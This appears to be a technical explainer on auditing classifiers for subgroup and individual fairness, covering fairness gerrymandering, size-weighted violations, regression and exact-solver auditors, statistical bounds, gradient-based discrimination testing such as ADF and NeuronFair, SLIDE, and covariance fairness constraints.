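An auditor who limits the search to a few protected attributes still has to check their combinations, because a model can be fair by each attribute separately and unfair to people who share two of them. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering. In their example, race and sex are independent, each splits the population in half, and a model approves only black men and white women:

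| Approval rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The model rejects every black woman and every white man, yet separate audits by sex and by race both find a parity gap of zero.

Trained models show milder versions of this. Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Adaptive Fairness Improvement Based on Causality Analysis*, trained a neural network on the Adult data and measured a parity gap of 0.25 by sex and 0.12 by race. The gap between the best-treated and worst-treated of the four combinations of sex and race was 0.31. This gap can't be smaller than the gap by sex, because the rate for each sex is an average of the rates for its two racial groups.

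Four combinations are easy to check, but larger families of groups require a search.

### Weighting a disparity by the size of the group

The gradient search for the highest expected discrimination score needed a minimum group size to exclude tiny groups. Kearns and colleagues build size into the measure instead. If a group makes up a share s of the population, r is the overall approval rate and r_in is the rate inside the group, its violation is:

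V(S) = s × |r − r_in|

A model is fair at level γ if no group in the chosen family has a violation above γ. The overall rate includes the group itself, so V(S) also equals s(1 − s) times the absolute discrimination score. A group and its complement therefore always have the same violation. In the loan example, group B makes up half of the applicants, and the bank approves 1/4 of group B compared with 1/2 of all applicants. Group B's violation is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125.

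The tolerance now depends on the group's size. At γ = 0.02, the rate in a group with half of the population may differ from the overall rate by up to 0.04, and the rate in a group with a tenth of the population may differ by up to 0.2. A group with less than 2% of the population cannot violate the limit, however far its rate is from the overall rate.

This weighting changes which group counts as the worst treated. Suppose a model approves half of all applicants but rejects every member of a minority that makes up 5% of them. The violation is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. If women and men apply in equal numbers, a model that approves 44% of women and 56% of men has a violation of 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03, so it ranks as less fair. An auditor who considers the complete exclusion of a minority worse should keep the unweighted score and set a minimum group size.

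The weighted measure is easier to handle mathematically because it does not divide by the size of the group. Without the absolute value, it is the sum of r − dᵢ over the group's members, divided by the number of people in the data. Its average over random groups therefore has an exact formula, whereas the expected discrimination score only approximates an average.

### Auditing is as hard as prediction

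Any group can be used to predict the model's decisions by predicting rejection for its members and approval for everyone else. For group B, this rule is right about six of the eight loan applicants, an accuracy of 0.75. If a model approves exactly half of the population and approves the group less often than that, the accuracy is 1/2 + 2V(S), which for group B is 0.5 + 0.25. The larger such a group's violation, the more accurate its rule, so searching for an accurate rule is a way to find a group with a large violation.

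Kearns and colleagues formalised this connection as an equivalence between auditing and weak agnostic learning. A weak agnostic learner receives a family of rules and some labelled examples. If a rule in the family predicts the labels better than a coin toss by a certain margin, the learner must find one that does so by a smaller margin. "Agnostic" means that no rule has to fit the examples perfectly. They proved that, for models that approve half of the population, an efficient algorithm for either task yields one for the other, with some loss in the margin.

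Agnostic learning is hard in the worst case, even for simple rules such as combinations of yes-or-no conditions or weighted sums with a cut-off. Auditing is therefore hard too, so under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can always find a sufficiently unfair group in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

*Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) proved that auditing groups defined by weighted sums remains hard even when the attributes follow a normal distribution. The proof assumes that learning with errors, a problem that underlies much of modern cryptography, is hard. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) extended the result to weighted sums without a constant term, the kind that Bajaj and colleagues use in their gradient search.

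Better starting points or step sizes therefore cannot make gradient search reliable on all data. However, the proofs use artificial data built to hide an unfairly treated group, so they do not show that lending or court records are hard to audit.

### Regression as an auditor

The equivalence also has a practical use, because ordinary learning methods often work well on problems that are hard in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues use linear regression. For demographic parity, the method amounts to three steps:

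1. Give each rejected person the value r and each approved person the value r − 1.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts these values from the protected attributes.
3. Put everyone with a positive predicted value into the group.

In the loan example, the values are 0.5 for rejected applicants and −0.5 for approved ones. If the only attribute is group (A or B), the regression predicts 0.25 for everyone in B and −0.25 for everyone in A, so it selects group B.

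The squared error of a linear regression has no poor local optima, unlike the expected discrimination score. But the regression minimises squared error instead of maximising the violation, so the group it finds may not be the one with the largest violation.

Kearns and colleagues also use this auditor to train fairer models, in a game between a Learner and an Auditor. In each round, the Learner fits a classifier that minimises its errors plus penalties for the groups found so far. The Auditor then looks for the group with the largest violation under the average of all classifiers so far. The final model uses a randomly chosen one of these classifiers for each decision. If both players could solve their problems perfectly, the game would converge to the most accurate model within the fairness limit.

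The experiments fall well short of these conditions. They use regression instead of perfect solvers and cap the total penalty at 10. With a cap of C, the theorem's bound allows violations to exceed the limit by 1/C or slightly more, which is at least 0.1 here. Even without any fairness limit, the largest violation found in the main dataset was only about 0.026, so the bound is not useful here and the method has to be judged by its results.

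That dataset describes 1,994 US communities. The model predicts whether a community is among the 30% with the most violent crime, and 18 attributes, mostly about race, define the groups. Kearns and colleagues compare false positive rates, the shares of lower-crime communities that the model wrongly labels as violent. They calculate the violation as before, except that s is now the share of all communities that are both in the group and lower-crime. The game produced a range of models, from an error rate of 0.12 with a violation of 0.025 to an error rate of 0.21 with no detected violation. Always predicting low crime gives an error rate of 0.30.

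Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, repeated the experiment and added three datasets:

| Dataset | Records | Protected attributes | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18 | violation fell from 0.026 to below 0.005 as error rose from 0.12 to 0.16 |
| Law School | 2,053 | 4 | fairness by single attributes almost ensured fairness to subgroups |
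| Student | 396 | 5 | violation fell to 0 as error rose by 2 percentage points |
| Adult | 2,021 | 3 | no convergence after about 180,000 rounds |

They also trained models to equalise false positive rates for one protected attribute at a time. On every dataset except Law School, these models had clearly larger subgroup violations than the game's models did at similar error rates. Fairness gerrymandering can therefore arise in ordinary training without anyone intending it.

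A low violation might still mean that the regression had missed the worst group. To check this, Kearns and colleagues reduced the protected attributes in the crime data to two, the percentages of white and black residents, and calculated the violation for 400 groups on a grid. The largest violation was 0.028 before fairness training and below 0.0028 after about 1,300 rounds. The regression had evidently not missed a serious violation, but searching over two attributes is easier than searching over the 18 in the main experiment. All these figures also come from the training data.

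### An exact search

Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, search for the worst group with a solver that can prove that it has found it. Their groups are combinations of attribute values, such as black women. The maximum subgroup discrepancy (MSD) compares how common each group is in two populations, which in an audit are the people a model approves and those it rejects:

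MSD = max over groups S of |P(S | approved) − P(S | rejected)|

In the loan example, group B makes up 1/4 of the approved applicants and 3/4 of the rejected ones, a discrepancy of 0.5. For any group, the discrepancy equals the violation divided by r(1 − r), here 0.125/0.25. Maximising either measure therefore identifies the same groups, as *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) points out. Like the violation, MSD can be low even when a small group is treated badly.

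The search uses mixed-integer optimisation, which handles problems where some variables must be whole numbers. A yes-or-no variable for each attribute value records whether the rule requires it, and constraints ensure that a person belongs to the group only if they meet every requirement. The solver first allows fractions between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy and gives an upper limit on the score. Gradient search uses fractions to choose a direction, but the solver uses them to rule out groups that cannot have the best score. It fixes the variables step by step and discards any branch whose upper limit is below the best score found so far.

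Němeček and colleagues tested the solver on ten comparisons from US census data, each covering between 13,837 and 378,817 people. Five had 14 attributes and about 5.8 billion possible groups. With a limit of ten minutes per run, the solver almost always found the group with the highest discrepancy and proved that no group had a higher one. The exceptions were 13 runs on three datasets that combined many attributes with many people. The hardness results concern the worst case, so they are consistent with these findings. Two other rule-learning programs never found a higher discrepancy, but the experiments did not include a gradient search.

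Five of the ten comparisons were between people with different recorded outcomes, such as Californians earning more or less than $50,000, and the other five were between residents of two states. None audited a trained model. The rules are also restrictive, because continuous attributes have to be sorted into bins (ten in these experiments) and a rule can require only one bin per attribute. Unlike the rules of Xu and Vreeken, they cannot cover an age range that spans several bins. In return, the exact search gives an upper limit on unfairness. *humancompatible.detect* (2025) describes a Python toolkit that runs the search and can also measure the discrepancy for a group the auditor names.

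The solver's limit applies to the people in the data. To extend it to the wider population, Němeček and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ:

true MSD ≤ measured MSD + 4 × √((2k + ln(2/δ)) / 2N)

Here k is the number of yes-or-no protected attributes and N is the size of the smaller sample, approved or rejected. For a margin of 0.05 with 95% confidence, the formula requires about 78,000 people in each sample for 10 attributes and 142,000 for 20. The required sample less than doubles, while the number of possible rules grows about 59,000-fold. The margin is still wide for audits of ordinary size, at 0.19 with 20 attributes and 10,000 people in each sample.

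### Why the largest gap is too large

A search that returns the largest of many measured gaps tends to overstate the true gap, because it favours groups in which chance has added to the difference. Suppose a fair model approves each of 1,000 people with probability 0.5, and an auditor splits them at random into two halves. The gap between the halves has a standard deviation of:

√(0.25/500 + 0.25/500) = 0.032

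With 10,000 independent splits, the largest gap would be about 0.12, even though the model treats everybody alike. Real subgroups overlap, which reduces the effect, but a search may cover billions of them. An auditor can measure the effect by repeatedly shuffling the decisions among the people and rerunning the search to see how large a gap it finds when decisions are unrelated to people's attributes.

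Chance affects the unweighted score most in small groups. If the group has 50 of the 1,000 people, the standard deviation of the gap rises to 0.073, so a search for the largest gap tends to pick small groups. Weighting by size reverses this, giving the violation a standard deviation of about 0.003 for the group of 50 and 0.008 for a group of 500. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) also warns that estimates for extremely small subgroups are uncertain.

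As a simple check on held-out data, the auditor searches one random half of the people, then calculates the chosen group's score in the other half. With 500 people in each half and a fair model, the largest of 10,000 independent gaps in the first half would be about 0.17. The same group's gap in the second half would be close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.045. The second estimate is unbiased because the people in that half were not used to choose the group. However, searching only half the data makes the search less sensitive, and if the second half does not confirm the gap, the model may still be unfair to other groups.

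### TestSGD: confidence in one group at a time

Zhang and Wang (2022), in *TESTSGD*, use artificial data to reduce sampling error. Their program lists every combination of conditions on the sensitive attributes that covers at least 5% of the training data. For each combination, it creates artificial people inside and outside the group by slightly changing one non-sensitive attribute of real people. It then compares how often the model makes the favourable prediction for each side. After more than 1,000 people per side, it stops as soon as the combined margin of error is at most 0.05:

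1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n) + 1.96 × √(b(1 − b)/n) ≤ 0.05

Here a and b are the two rates and n is the number of people each rate covers. In an example based on Adult, the rates are 28.3% for white men aged 40 to 59 and 9.1% for everyone else, so the score is 0.192, with a margin of 0.046. Each rate has 95% confidence, so Zhang and Wang report 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% confidence for the difference. Their margin is cautious for a single group, since the usual formula for two independent samples gives 0.033 at 95% confidence.

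But the program ranks the groups and reports those with the highest scores, and Zhang and Wang describe no correction for this. On the crime data, it tested 13,282 groups. At 90.25% confidence, up to about 1,300 of the intervals could miss the true value, and the top-ranked groups are the most likely to have overstated scores. The highest score was 0.61, far too large for this error to explain. The result for a model that detects toxic comments on Wikipedia is less certain, because the highest score among 732 groups was only 0.065.

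The margin also describes the data on artificial people, so it can be much too narrow for the wider population. A thousand slightly altered copies of 100 real communities contain little more information about other communities than the original 100.

In addition, the minimum size applies to the group but not to its complement. For a bank's marketing model, the program reported discrimination against customers aged 10 to 89, with a score of 0.38. The comparison group is customers aged 90 or over, who are probably a handful of the 45,000 people in the data, so the weighted violation would be close to zero.

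Zhang and Wang report higher scores than the regression auditor found on the same models, for example 0.62 compared with 0.22 on the COMPAS data. This does not show that their search is better, because they rank groups by the unweighted difference, which the regression auditor does not try to maximise, and the two methods consider different families of groups.

### Guarantees for every group at once

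Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, calculate confidence bounds that hold for all groups simultaneously. They use the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by drawing new samples from the data with replacement. For each new sample, they record the largest change in any group's disparity from its original value. They use the 95th percentile of these changes to set the margin of error. In large samples, there is then about a 95% probability that every bound is correct, including the one for whichever group looks worst. Auditors can use upper bounds to certify that no group in the family has a disparity above a chosen limit, in the wider population as well as in the data.

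Without scaling, small groups would dominate the largest movement because their rates fluctuate most. Cherian and Candès therefore scale each movement by a factor that depends on group size, which gives small groups wide margins without widening those of larger groups. In simulations with a target of 90%, all bounds held at once in 81% to 87% of trials with 100 to 400 people, and in 87% to 91% of trials with 800 or 1,600.

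The guarantee covers even infinite families of groups, such as those defined by weighted sums. But for each new sample, the auditor must find the largest movement over the whole family, which means solving a hard search problem hundreds of times. If a heuristic misses the largest movements, the margins will be too narrow and the bounds will fail more often than stated.

When the aim is to flag suspicious groups for investigation, Cherian and Candès accept a weaker guarantee, which limits the expected share of flags that are false. For each group, they calculate how surprising the observed disparity would be if the true disparity were within the tolerance. They then use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many hypotheses, to choose which groups to flag. In the COMPAS data, they looked for combinations of race, sex and age with false positive rates more than 5 percentage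 points above average, and limited the expected share of false flags to 10%. The method flagged nearly every group under 25. Among black defendants, the excess was concentrated in the young.

This procedure needs a finite list of groups. For larger families, Cherian and Candès suggest using part of the data to find candidate groups, for example with a regression tree, and the rest to test them. A gradient search could replace the tree. Even if it missed a badly treated group, the limit on false flags would still apply to the groups the auditor tested.

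## Conditions that hold or fail for each person

A lender can approve men and women equally often and still reject some women whom it would have approved as men. Comparing group rates does not detect this, so some researchers apply a condition to each person instead. The simplest version changes only a protected attribute. If x describes a person and x′ describes the same person with a different sex, both must receive the same decision:

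H(f(x)) = H(f(x′))

If the attribute has several values, as race does, the decision must be the same for all of them. A broader version compares people who are only similar. *SLIDE* (Kim, Ohn and colleagues, 2022) gives its original form as D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′), where D measures the difference between two outputs and d the difference between two people. The designer has to choose d, which means deciding how different two applicants must be before they may be treated differently.

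Either condition holds or fails for one person at a time. The score for a population is the share of people for whom it fails, which Zhang and Sun call the causal discrimination score when only protected attributes change. This share can be zero when the parity gap is large, and large when the parity gap is zero. Suppose four people apply for a loan, and the bank considers either a single income cut-off of $45,000 or separate cut-offs of $55,000 for group A and $35,000 for group B:

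| Applicant | Income | Single cut-off | With group changed | Separate cut-offs | With group changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $60,000 | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| A2 | $50,000 | approve | approve | reject | approve |
| B1 | $40,000 | reject | reject | approve | reject |
| B2 | $30,000 | reject | reject | reject | reject |

The single cut-off has the largest possible parity gap, 1, but nobody's decision depends on their group, so the share of failures is 0. The separate cut-offs reduce the parity gap to 0, but A2 and B1 would each receive a different decision in the other group, so the share of failures is 1/2. Any model that never receives the protected attribute passes the per-person test, even if it relies on features that closely track that attribute.

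If both groups had the same distribution of other attributes, the parity gap could not exceed the share of failures, because only decisions that depend on the group itself could make the rates differ. In Zhang and Sun's Adult network, the share of failures by race was 0.117, close to the parity gap of 0.12. Their COMPAS network had a larger parity gap, 0.151, but its share of failures was only 0.028, about a quarter of the Adult network's, so the two measures rank the networks in opposite orders. Most of the COMPAS network's parity gap probably comes from other attributes that differ between the racial groups.

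### Searching for people whose decision would change

An auditor can also use gradients to look for individuals who fail the test. The model stays fixed, as in a search for groups, but the search adjusts a person's attributes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020) developed this method, called ADF, in *White-box fairness testing through adversarial sampling*. It is designed to increase the difference between the network's outputs for a person x and a counterpart x′ who differs only in protected attributes. The decisions differ once the outputs fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

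The global phase looks for varied cases, starting from real people in the data:

1. Check whether any change to the protected attributes changes the person's decision. If so, keep the person and stop.
2. Otherwise, choose the counterpart whose output differs most from the person's.
3. Calculate the slope of the loss with respect to each unprotected attribute, for both people. Wherever the two slopes have the same sign, move that attribute one unit in that direction for both.
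4. Reset any value outside its permitted range, and repeat up to ten times.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot maximise the difference directly. In effect, the third step raises the loss for both people, which usually moves both outputs towards the threshold. If the outputs are far apart, one is likely to cross it before the other.

The local phase then looks for more cases near each one found. It picks an unprotected attribute at random, favouring those with small slopes, and moves it one unit up or down. Changing an attribute with a small slope barely changes the outputs, so the two decisions are likely to remain different. In one example from the Adult data, the search changed a person's working week from 41 hours to 40 and counted the result as a new case.

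*Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021), an extended version of the work, compared ADF with Aequitas, an earlier tool that randomly changes people's attributes, favouring attributes that have produced cases before. For age on the Adult data, ADF found 256,980 cases and Aequitas 6,045. Across six tests on tables of personal data, ADF found about 25 times as many cases as Aequitas on average. It took 59 to 107 seconds per 1,000 cases, about half as long as Aequitas.

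Later methods follow different slopes. EIDIG, which Zhang and Zhang, in *Efficient white-box fairness testing through gradient search*, introduced, uses the slope of the model's output instead of the loss and recalculates it less often. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *NeuronFair*, follow the neurons whose activity changes most when the protected attribute changes. Their comparison for sex on the Adult data gave these results:

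| Method | Slope used | Cases found | Seconds per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | none | 1,995 | 346 |
| ADF | loss | 33,365 | 298 |
| EIDIG | output | 57,386 | 156 |
| NeuronFair | selected neurons | 122,370 | 122 |

These three gradient methods need access to the network's internals. *MAFT* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removes that requirement by estimating each slope from outputs alone. It raises one attribute by a small amount h and divides the resulting change in the output by h. MAFT performed about as well as EIDIG. It still needs the model's probabilities, because a small change to one attribute rarely changes a yes-or-no decision.

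### Weak slopes, near-duplicates and impossible people

When a network is almost certain about a person, its loss is nearly flat around that person, and Zheng and colleagues report that vanishing gradients can make the search fail. ADF's global phase uses only the sign of each slope, so even a tiny slope gives a direction unless the computer rounds it to zero. NeuronFair starts from a hidden layer, which shortens the chain of multiplications that can shrink a slope. On the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute, ADF found 261 cases among 1,000 people generated in the global phase, and NeuronFair found 864.

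The totals also include many near-copies. For age on Adult, ADF's global phase found 658 starting cases, so the final total is about 390 for each of them. Zhang and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but two people who differ only by one working hour still count as separate cases.

Some generated people could not exist. Zheng and colleagues mention a possible 150-year-old, whom a range check would correct. But a range check treats each attribute separately, so it would allow a 17-year-old with a doctorate. It can also introduce errors. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the code 100 means that a person's native country is missing. The search subtracted 1 from this code, and the range check then reset the result to 39, the code for an actual country.

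Changing only the protected attribute can create an implausible person, such as a woman still listed as a husband in the Adult data. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) warns that unrealistic tests can produce false positives. *TabChange* (Dahal and Kacker, 2026) proposes changing related attributes as well. The program first measures how strongly the protected attribute is related to the others. If the relationship is weak, it changes only the protected attribute. If the relationship is strong, a neural network removes information about the old value from its description of the person and reconstructs the person with the new value.

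If the program changes a person's occupation along with their sex, the result is more realistic, but the test measures something different. A lender that considers only occupation could then fail. Whether that counts as discrimination depends on whether occupation is a legitimate reason for the difference, which can't be determined from the data.

### Why the number of cases is not a rate

ADF searches for people near the threshold and then around every failure it finds, so failures are much more common among the people it generates than among people in general. For age on Adult, the condition failed for 52% of the distinct people ADF generated, compared with 10.9% of the randomly generated people Zhang and colleagues tested on the same model.

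The counts cannot rank models by how often they fail. ADF found 364,758 cases for age in a bank's marketing data and 139,179 for race on Adult, but the first model failed for 4.6% of randomly generated people and the second for 9.8%.

Even the figures from randomly generated attributes do not describe a real population, because many of the combinations are rare or impossible. To estimate the share of a bank's applicants whose decisions would change, an auditor should draw a random sample of actual applicants, change each one's protected attribute and count the changed decisions, which requires no gradients. With 1,000 applicants and a share of 10%, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points at 95% confidence.

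The search is more useful for finding rare failures and for repairing a model. Zhang and colleagues retrained their networks with 5% of the cases they had found. On the Adult dataset, with age as the protected attribute, this reduced the share of failures among randomly generated people from 10.9% to 2.3%.

### Testing in 2025 and 2026

Most recent work still rewards finding large numbers of cases. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) defines the goal as finding as many unique cases as possible, in datasets that allow between 9.2 million and 4.13 × 10¹⁵ different people. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) notes that such methods typically report that cases exist but don't measure whether disparities between groups are statistically significant.

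Exact solvers give a stronger result. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes how a solver can take two copies of a network, require their inputs to match on all unprotected attributes, and check whether the outputs can differ by more than a tolerance. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) uses this kind of search either to certify that a network has no failures or to return an example of one. According to *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), FairQuant also calculates what proportion of possible inputs is certifiably fair or unfair. That proportion, too, can differ from the share among real applicants.

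*FairLint-DL* (Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, 2026) builds gradient search into a code editor extension. The tool trains its own network on a dataset and reports results within about 12 seconds once that network is ready. To calculate its main score, it averages the predicted probability over all versions of a person with different protected attributes, then takes the entropy of that average, a measure of uncertainty. It flags anyone who scores above 0.1 bits, which includes everyone with an average probability between about 1.3% and 98.7%, whether or not changing their protected attributes would change the decision.

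A model that ignored protected attributes and gave everybody a probability of 65% would score 0.93 bits and fail the condition for every person. On German Credit, the tool flagged all 200 people tested, with an average of 0.935 bits. Each person's lowest probability was on average 94% of their highest, so changing the protected attributes had little effect on the predictions. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari interpret a similar result on Adult as showing that nearly everyone's prediction changes with their protected attributes, but the score cannot establish this.

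### SLIDE: training with a limit on the share

Kim and colleagues train models with a limit on the share of people treated differently from a near neighbour. For each person X, they consider every possible neighbour v within a distance ε and take the largest difference in output. The score is the probability that this difference exceeds a tolerance γ:

U(f) = P(max D(f(X), f(v)) > γ), with the maximum over all v such that d(X, v) ≤ ε

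The neighbour does not have to be a real person, so training must search for the worst one. If the search misses it, the calculated share may be too low.

Let z be the largest difference minus γ. The exact score is the average of the step function H(z), which SLIDE replaces with a short ramp of width τ:

- 0 if z ≤ 0
- z/τ if 0 < z ≤ τ
- 1 if z > τ

A common alternative is the hinge, which equals 1 + z, or 0 if that is negative. With γ = 0.1 and τ = 0.1, four people might give these values:

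| Largest difference | z | Exact count | SLIDE | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.375 | 1.1 |

The hinge average is above 1 although only half of the people fail. It would still be at least 0.9 if the model treated all neighbours identically, so a designer cannot read it as the share of people who fail. SLIDE stays between 0 and 1, but it undercounts people just above the tolerance. Its slope is also zero far above the tolerance, so the worst-treated person in the table does not affect the next training step.

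Kim and colleagues prove that SLIDE is "fairness-consistent", which means that the true share exceeds the chosen limit by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the training sample grows. The excess is at most of the order of:

δ + Mτ + R + √(log n / n)

Here n is the sample size, δ is the slack the designer allows in the limit, and R reflects how flexible the model class is. M measures how densely people cluster around the tolerance. The designer must reduce δ and τ as the sample grows, and the guarantee is useful only if M stays bounded. Another theorem shows that, for suitable neural networks, the loss also approaches that of the best fair model. It assumes that this best model is smooth and that the true score changes at most in proportion to the model's outputs.

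The condition on M matters because M depends on the trained model. If training left 40% of people above the tolerance by only τ/100, SLIDE would give a share of 0.004 instead of 0.4. Kim and colleagues therefore compare SLIDE with a version whose ramp lies just below the tolerance, and suggest rejecting the model if the discrepancy exceeds 10% of its unfairness score. Their models passed this check. The proofs also assume that training finds the best solution under the limit, which gradient descent cannot guarantee because SLIDE is not convex. Kim and colleagues train from several random starting points and keep the fairest model at a given accuracy.

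They compared SLIDE with the hinge on three datasets, training separate models for demographic parity and for the per-person condition. For the latter, they measured how often a decision changed with the protected attribute, which is related to the share that SLIDE limits but not identical to it:

| Dataset | Parity gap, hinge | Parity gap, SLIDE | Changed decisions, hinge | Changed decisions, SLIDE |
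|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.013 | 0.007 | 8.4% | 8.0% |
| Bank | 0.015 | 0.013 | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Law | 0.013 | 0.008 | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Accuracy differed by no more than about 0.6 percentage points. SLIDE clearly reduced the parity gap on Adult and Law, but the per-person improvements were roughly equal to or smaller than the reported variation between runs. The benefit was larger in a separate test on Adult with different data preparation, where changing both sex and race altered 3.3% of decisions with the hinge and 1.5% with SLIDE, at almost the same accuracy.

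## The covariance constraint: a convex score that can be zero while the model is unfair

SLIDE is not convex, so Kim and colleagues had to train from several starting points. An earlier paper, *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2015), avoids this problem by using the model's raw output in place of each decision. It limits the covariance between this output and group membership. The covariance is positive if members of one group tend to have higher outputs and negative if they tend to have lower ones.

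### From covariance to the parity gap

Let mᵢ be 1 if person i belongs to group A and 0 if they belong to group B, and let p be group A's share of the n people. The constraint is:

|(1/n) × Σ(mᵢ − p)f(xᵢ)| ≤ c

Members of A have a weight of 1 − p in this sum and members of B have a weight of −p. Group A contains pn people and group B contains (1 − p)n, so, writing f̄_A and f̄_B for the groups' average outputs:

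(1/n) × Σ(mᵢ − p)f(xᵢ) = p(1 − p)f̄_A − (1 − p)p f̄_B = p(1 − p) × (f̄_A − f̄_B)

The parity gap is the difference between the groups' averages of H(f(x)). Replacing the step function H(f) with f gives the linear score, f̄_A − f̄_B. The covariance is therefore this linear surrogate for the parity gap, multiplied by the product of the two groups' shares.

The limit c is hard to interpret because the gap it allows between groups depends on their relative sizes and on the scale of the outputs. If the groups are equal in size, a covariance limit of 0.01 allows their average outputs to differ by up to 0.04. If one group makes up 5% of the population, the same limit allows a difference of up to 0.21. Doubling every output doubles the covariance without changing any decision.

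### Why Zafar and colleagues wanted a convex score

Zafar and colleagues wanted to guarantee a minimum ratio between the groups' approval rates, as in the four-fifths rule. The ratio is not convex and has the same flat steps as the parity gap, so they constrained the covariance instead. A linear model's output is a weighted sum of features, so its linear score is:

f̄_A − f̄_B = w · (x̄_A − x̄_B)

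Here w is the vector of weights, and x̄_A and x̄_B are the two groups' average feature vectors. The limit on the covariance becomes two linear inequalities in w. Minimising a convex loss under these constraints is still a convex problem, so a standard solver can find the lowest loss for any given limit. The trained model can make decisions without group membership as an input.

The constraint compares only the groups' average features. If income were the only feature whose average differed between the groups, a limit of zero would remove income from the model and restrict nothing else, even if the other features were distributed very differently in each group around the same averages.

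In their first experiments, Zafar and colleagues trained logistic regression models and support vector machines, another standard type of classifier, on the Adult data and on a bank's marketing records. As they tightened the limit, the ratio of approval rates in the training data rose, reaching 1 at zero covariance. Accuracy often fell only slightly. A competing method that resampled the training data never reached a ratio of 0.8.

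On Adult, the constrained models made fewer favourable predictions for men and more for women. On the bank's data, they reached parity only by making fewer favourable predictions for the favoured age group. A bank looking for new customers might not want that, so Zafar and colleagues added a version that minimises the covariance within a limit on the loss. This version can also prevent the new model from rejecting people whom the original model approved.

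They acknowledged that they had seen the link between covariance and the approval ratio only in experiments. They also stated that a model that satisfies parity will have a covariance close to zero in a large enough sample. But neither parity nor zero covariance guarantees the other.

### Equal averages and unequal decisions

In the loan example, group A's outputs are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5, and group B's are −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 1.5. Both groups average 0, so the linear score is 0. The bank would therefore satisfy the covariance constraint at any limit, including zero, even though the parity gap is 0.5.

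*Fairness-aware Classification* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2018) gives two similar examples. In one, the linear score is 0 and the parity gap is 0.25. In the other, the parity gap is 0 and the linear score is 0.5, so a tight limit on the score would exclude a fair model.

Larger groups allow larger gaps. Suppose 99 of 100 people in group A have an output of 0.1 and the last has −9.9, while group B's outputs are the same with the signs reversed. The score is still 0, but the parity gap is 0.98. *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) derives the same constraint from bounds on the step function, and these bounds show why it guarantees so little. If every output lies between −M and M, then H(f) is at least f/M and at most 1 + f/M, which gives:

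G ≤ 1 + (f̄_A − f̄_B)/M

When the score is zero, this means only that the gap is at most 1, which is true of every classifier.

Lohaus and colleagues point out that the linear score also does not depend on the intercept. If f(x) = g(x) + b, then:

f̄_A − f̄_B = (ḡ_A + b) − (ḡ_B + b) = ḡ_A − ḡ_B

For the eight applicants, changing the intercept b gives parity gaps of −0.25, 0 and 0.5, while the linear score stays at 0. During training, the loss alone determines b, so the constraint does not prevent an intercept that favours one group.

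The constraint works better when the groups' outputs have similarly shaped distributions. If both are normal with the same standard deviation, equal averages make the distributions identical, and the approval rates match at every threshold. This may explain the good early results with linear models, whose outputs may be close to normal because they add up many features. But the standard deviations have to match too. With an average of −1 in both groups and standard deviations of 1 and 2, the approval rates are 16% and 31%, which fails the four-fifths rule.

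### How a flexible model satisfies the constraint

A flexible model can change the outputs for a few people without affecting many others. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people, with average outputs of 0.5 and −0.5. Lowering the output for one already rejected member of group A by 100 reduces that group's average by 1, so the linear score falls from 1 to 0 without any decision changing. A real model would usually spread the change over several people, but the effect on the score is the same.

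Lohaus and colleagues showed this on 1,000 training examples from Adult. They varied the fairness limit and the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps a model simple. Tightening the fairness limit had no effect on the parity gap when regularisation was weak, and reduced it only when regularisation was strong enough.

Outputs far from the threshold also occur in simpler models. In *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) classed 7.6% of logistic regression outputs on Adult, 5.1% on COMPAS and 0.8% on the bank's marketing data as unusually distant. Nearly all belonged to people with positive predictions. A few people with very high outputs can therefore raise a group's average and hide a low approval rate.

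### Ignoring the distance on one side

*Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2016) proposed a second constraint, designed to equalise the groups' error rates. It replaces the output with a function that is zero for people the model classifies correctly and, for those it misclassifies, minus their distance from the threshold. Restricting the sum to people with a positive true outcome gives a constraint on false negatives, and restricting it to those with a negative true outcome gives one on false positives.

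In one test on 10,000 artificial people, an unconstrained model had false positive rates of 25% and 6% in the two groups. Tightening the constraint brought the rates together, while accuracy fell steadily. In another test, the groups' false positive rates differed by 0.25 and their false negative rates by 0.14, and correcting only one gap could widen the other. Correcting both caused a large drop in accuracy.

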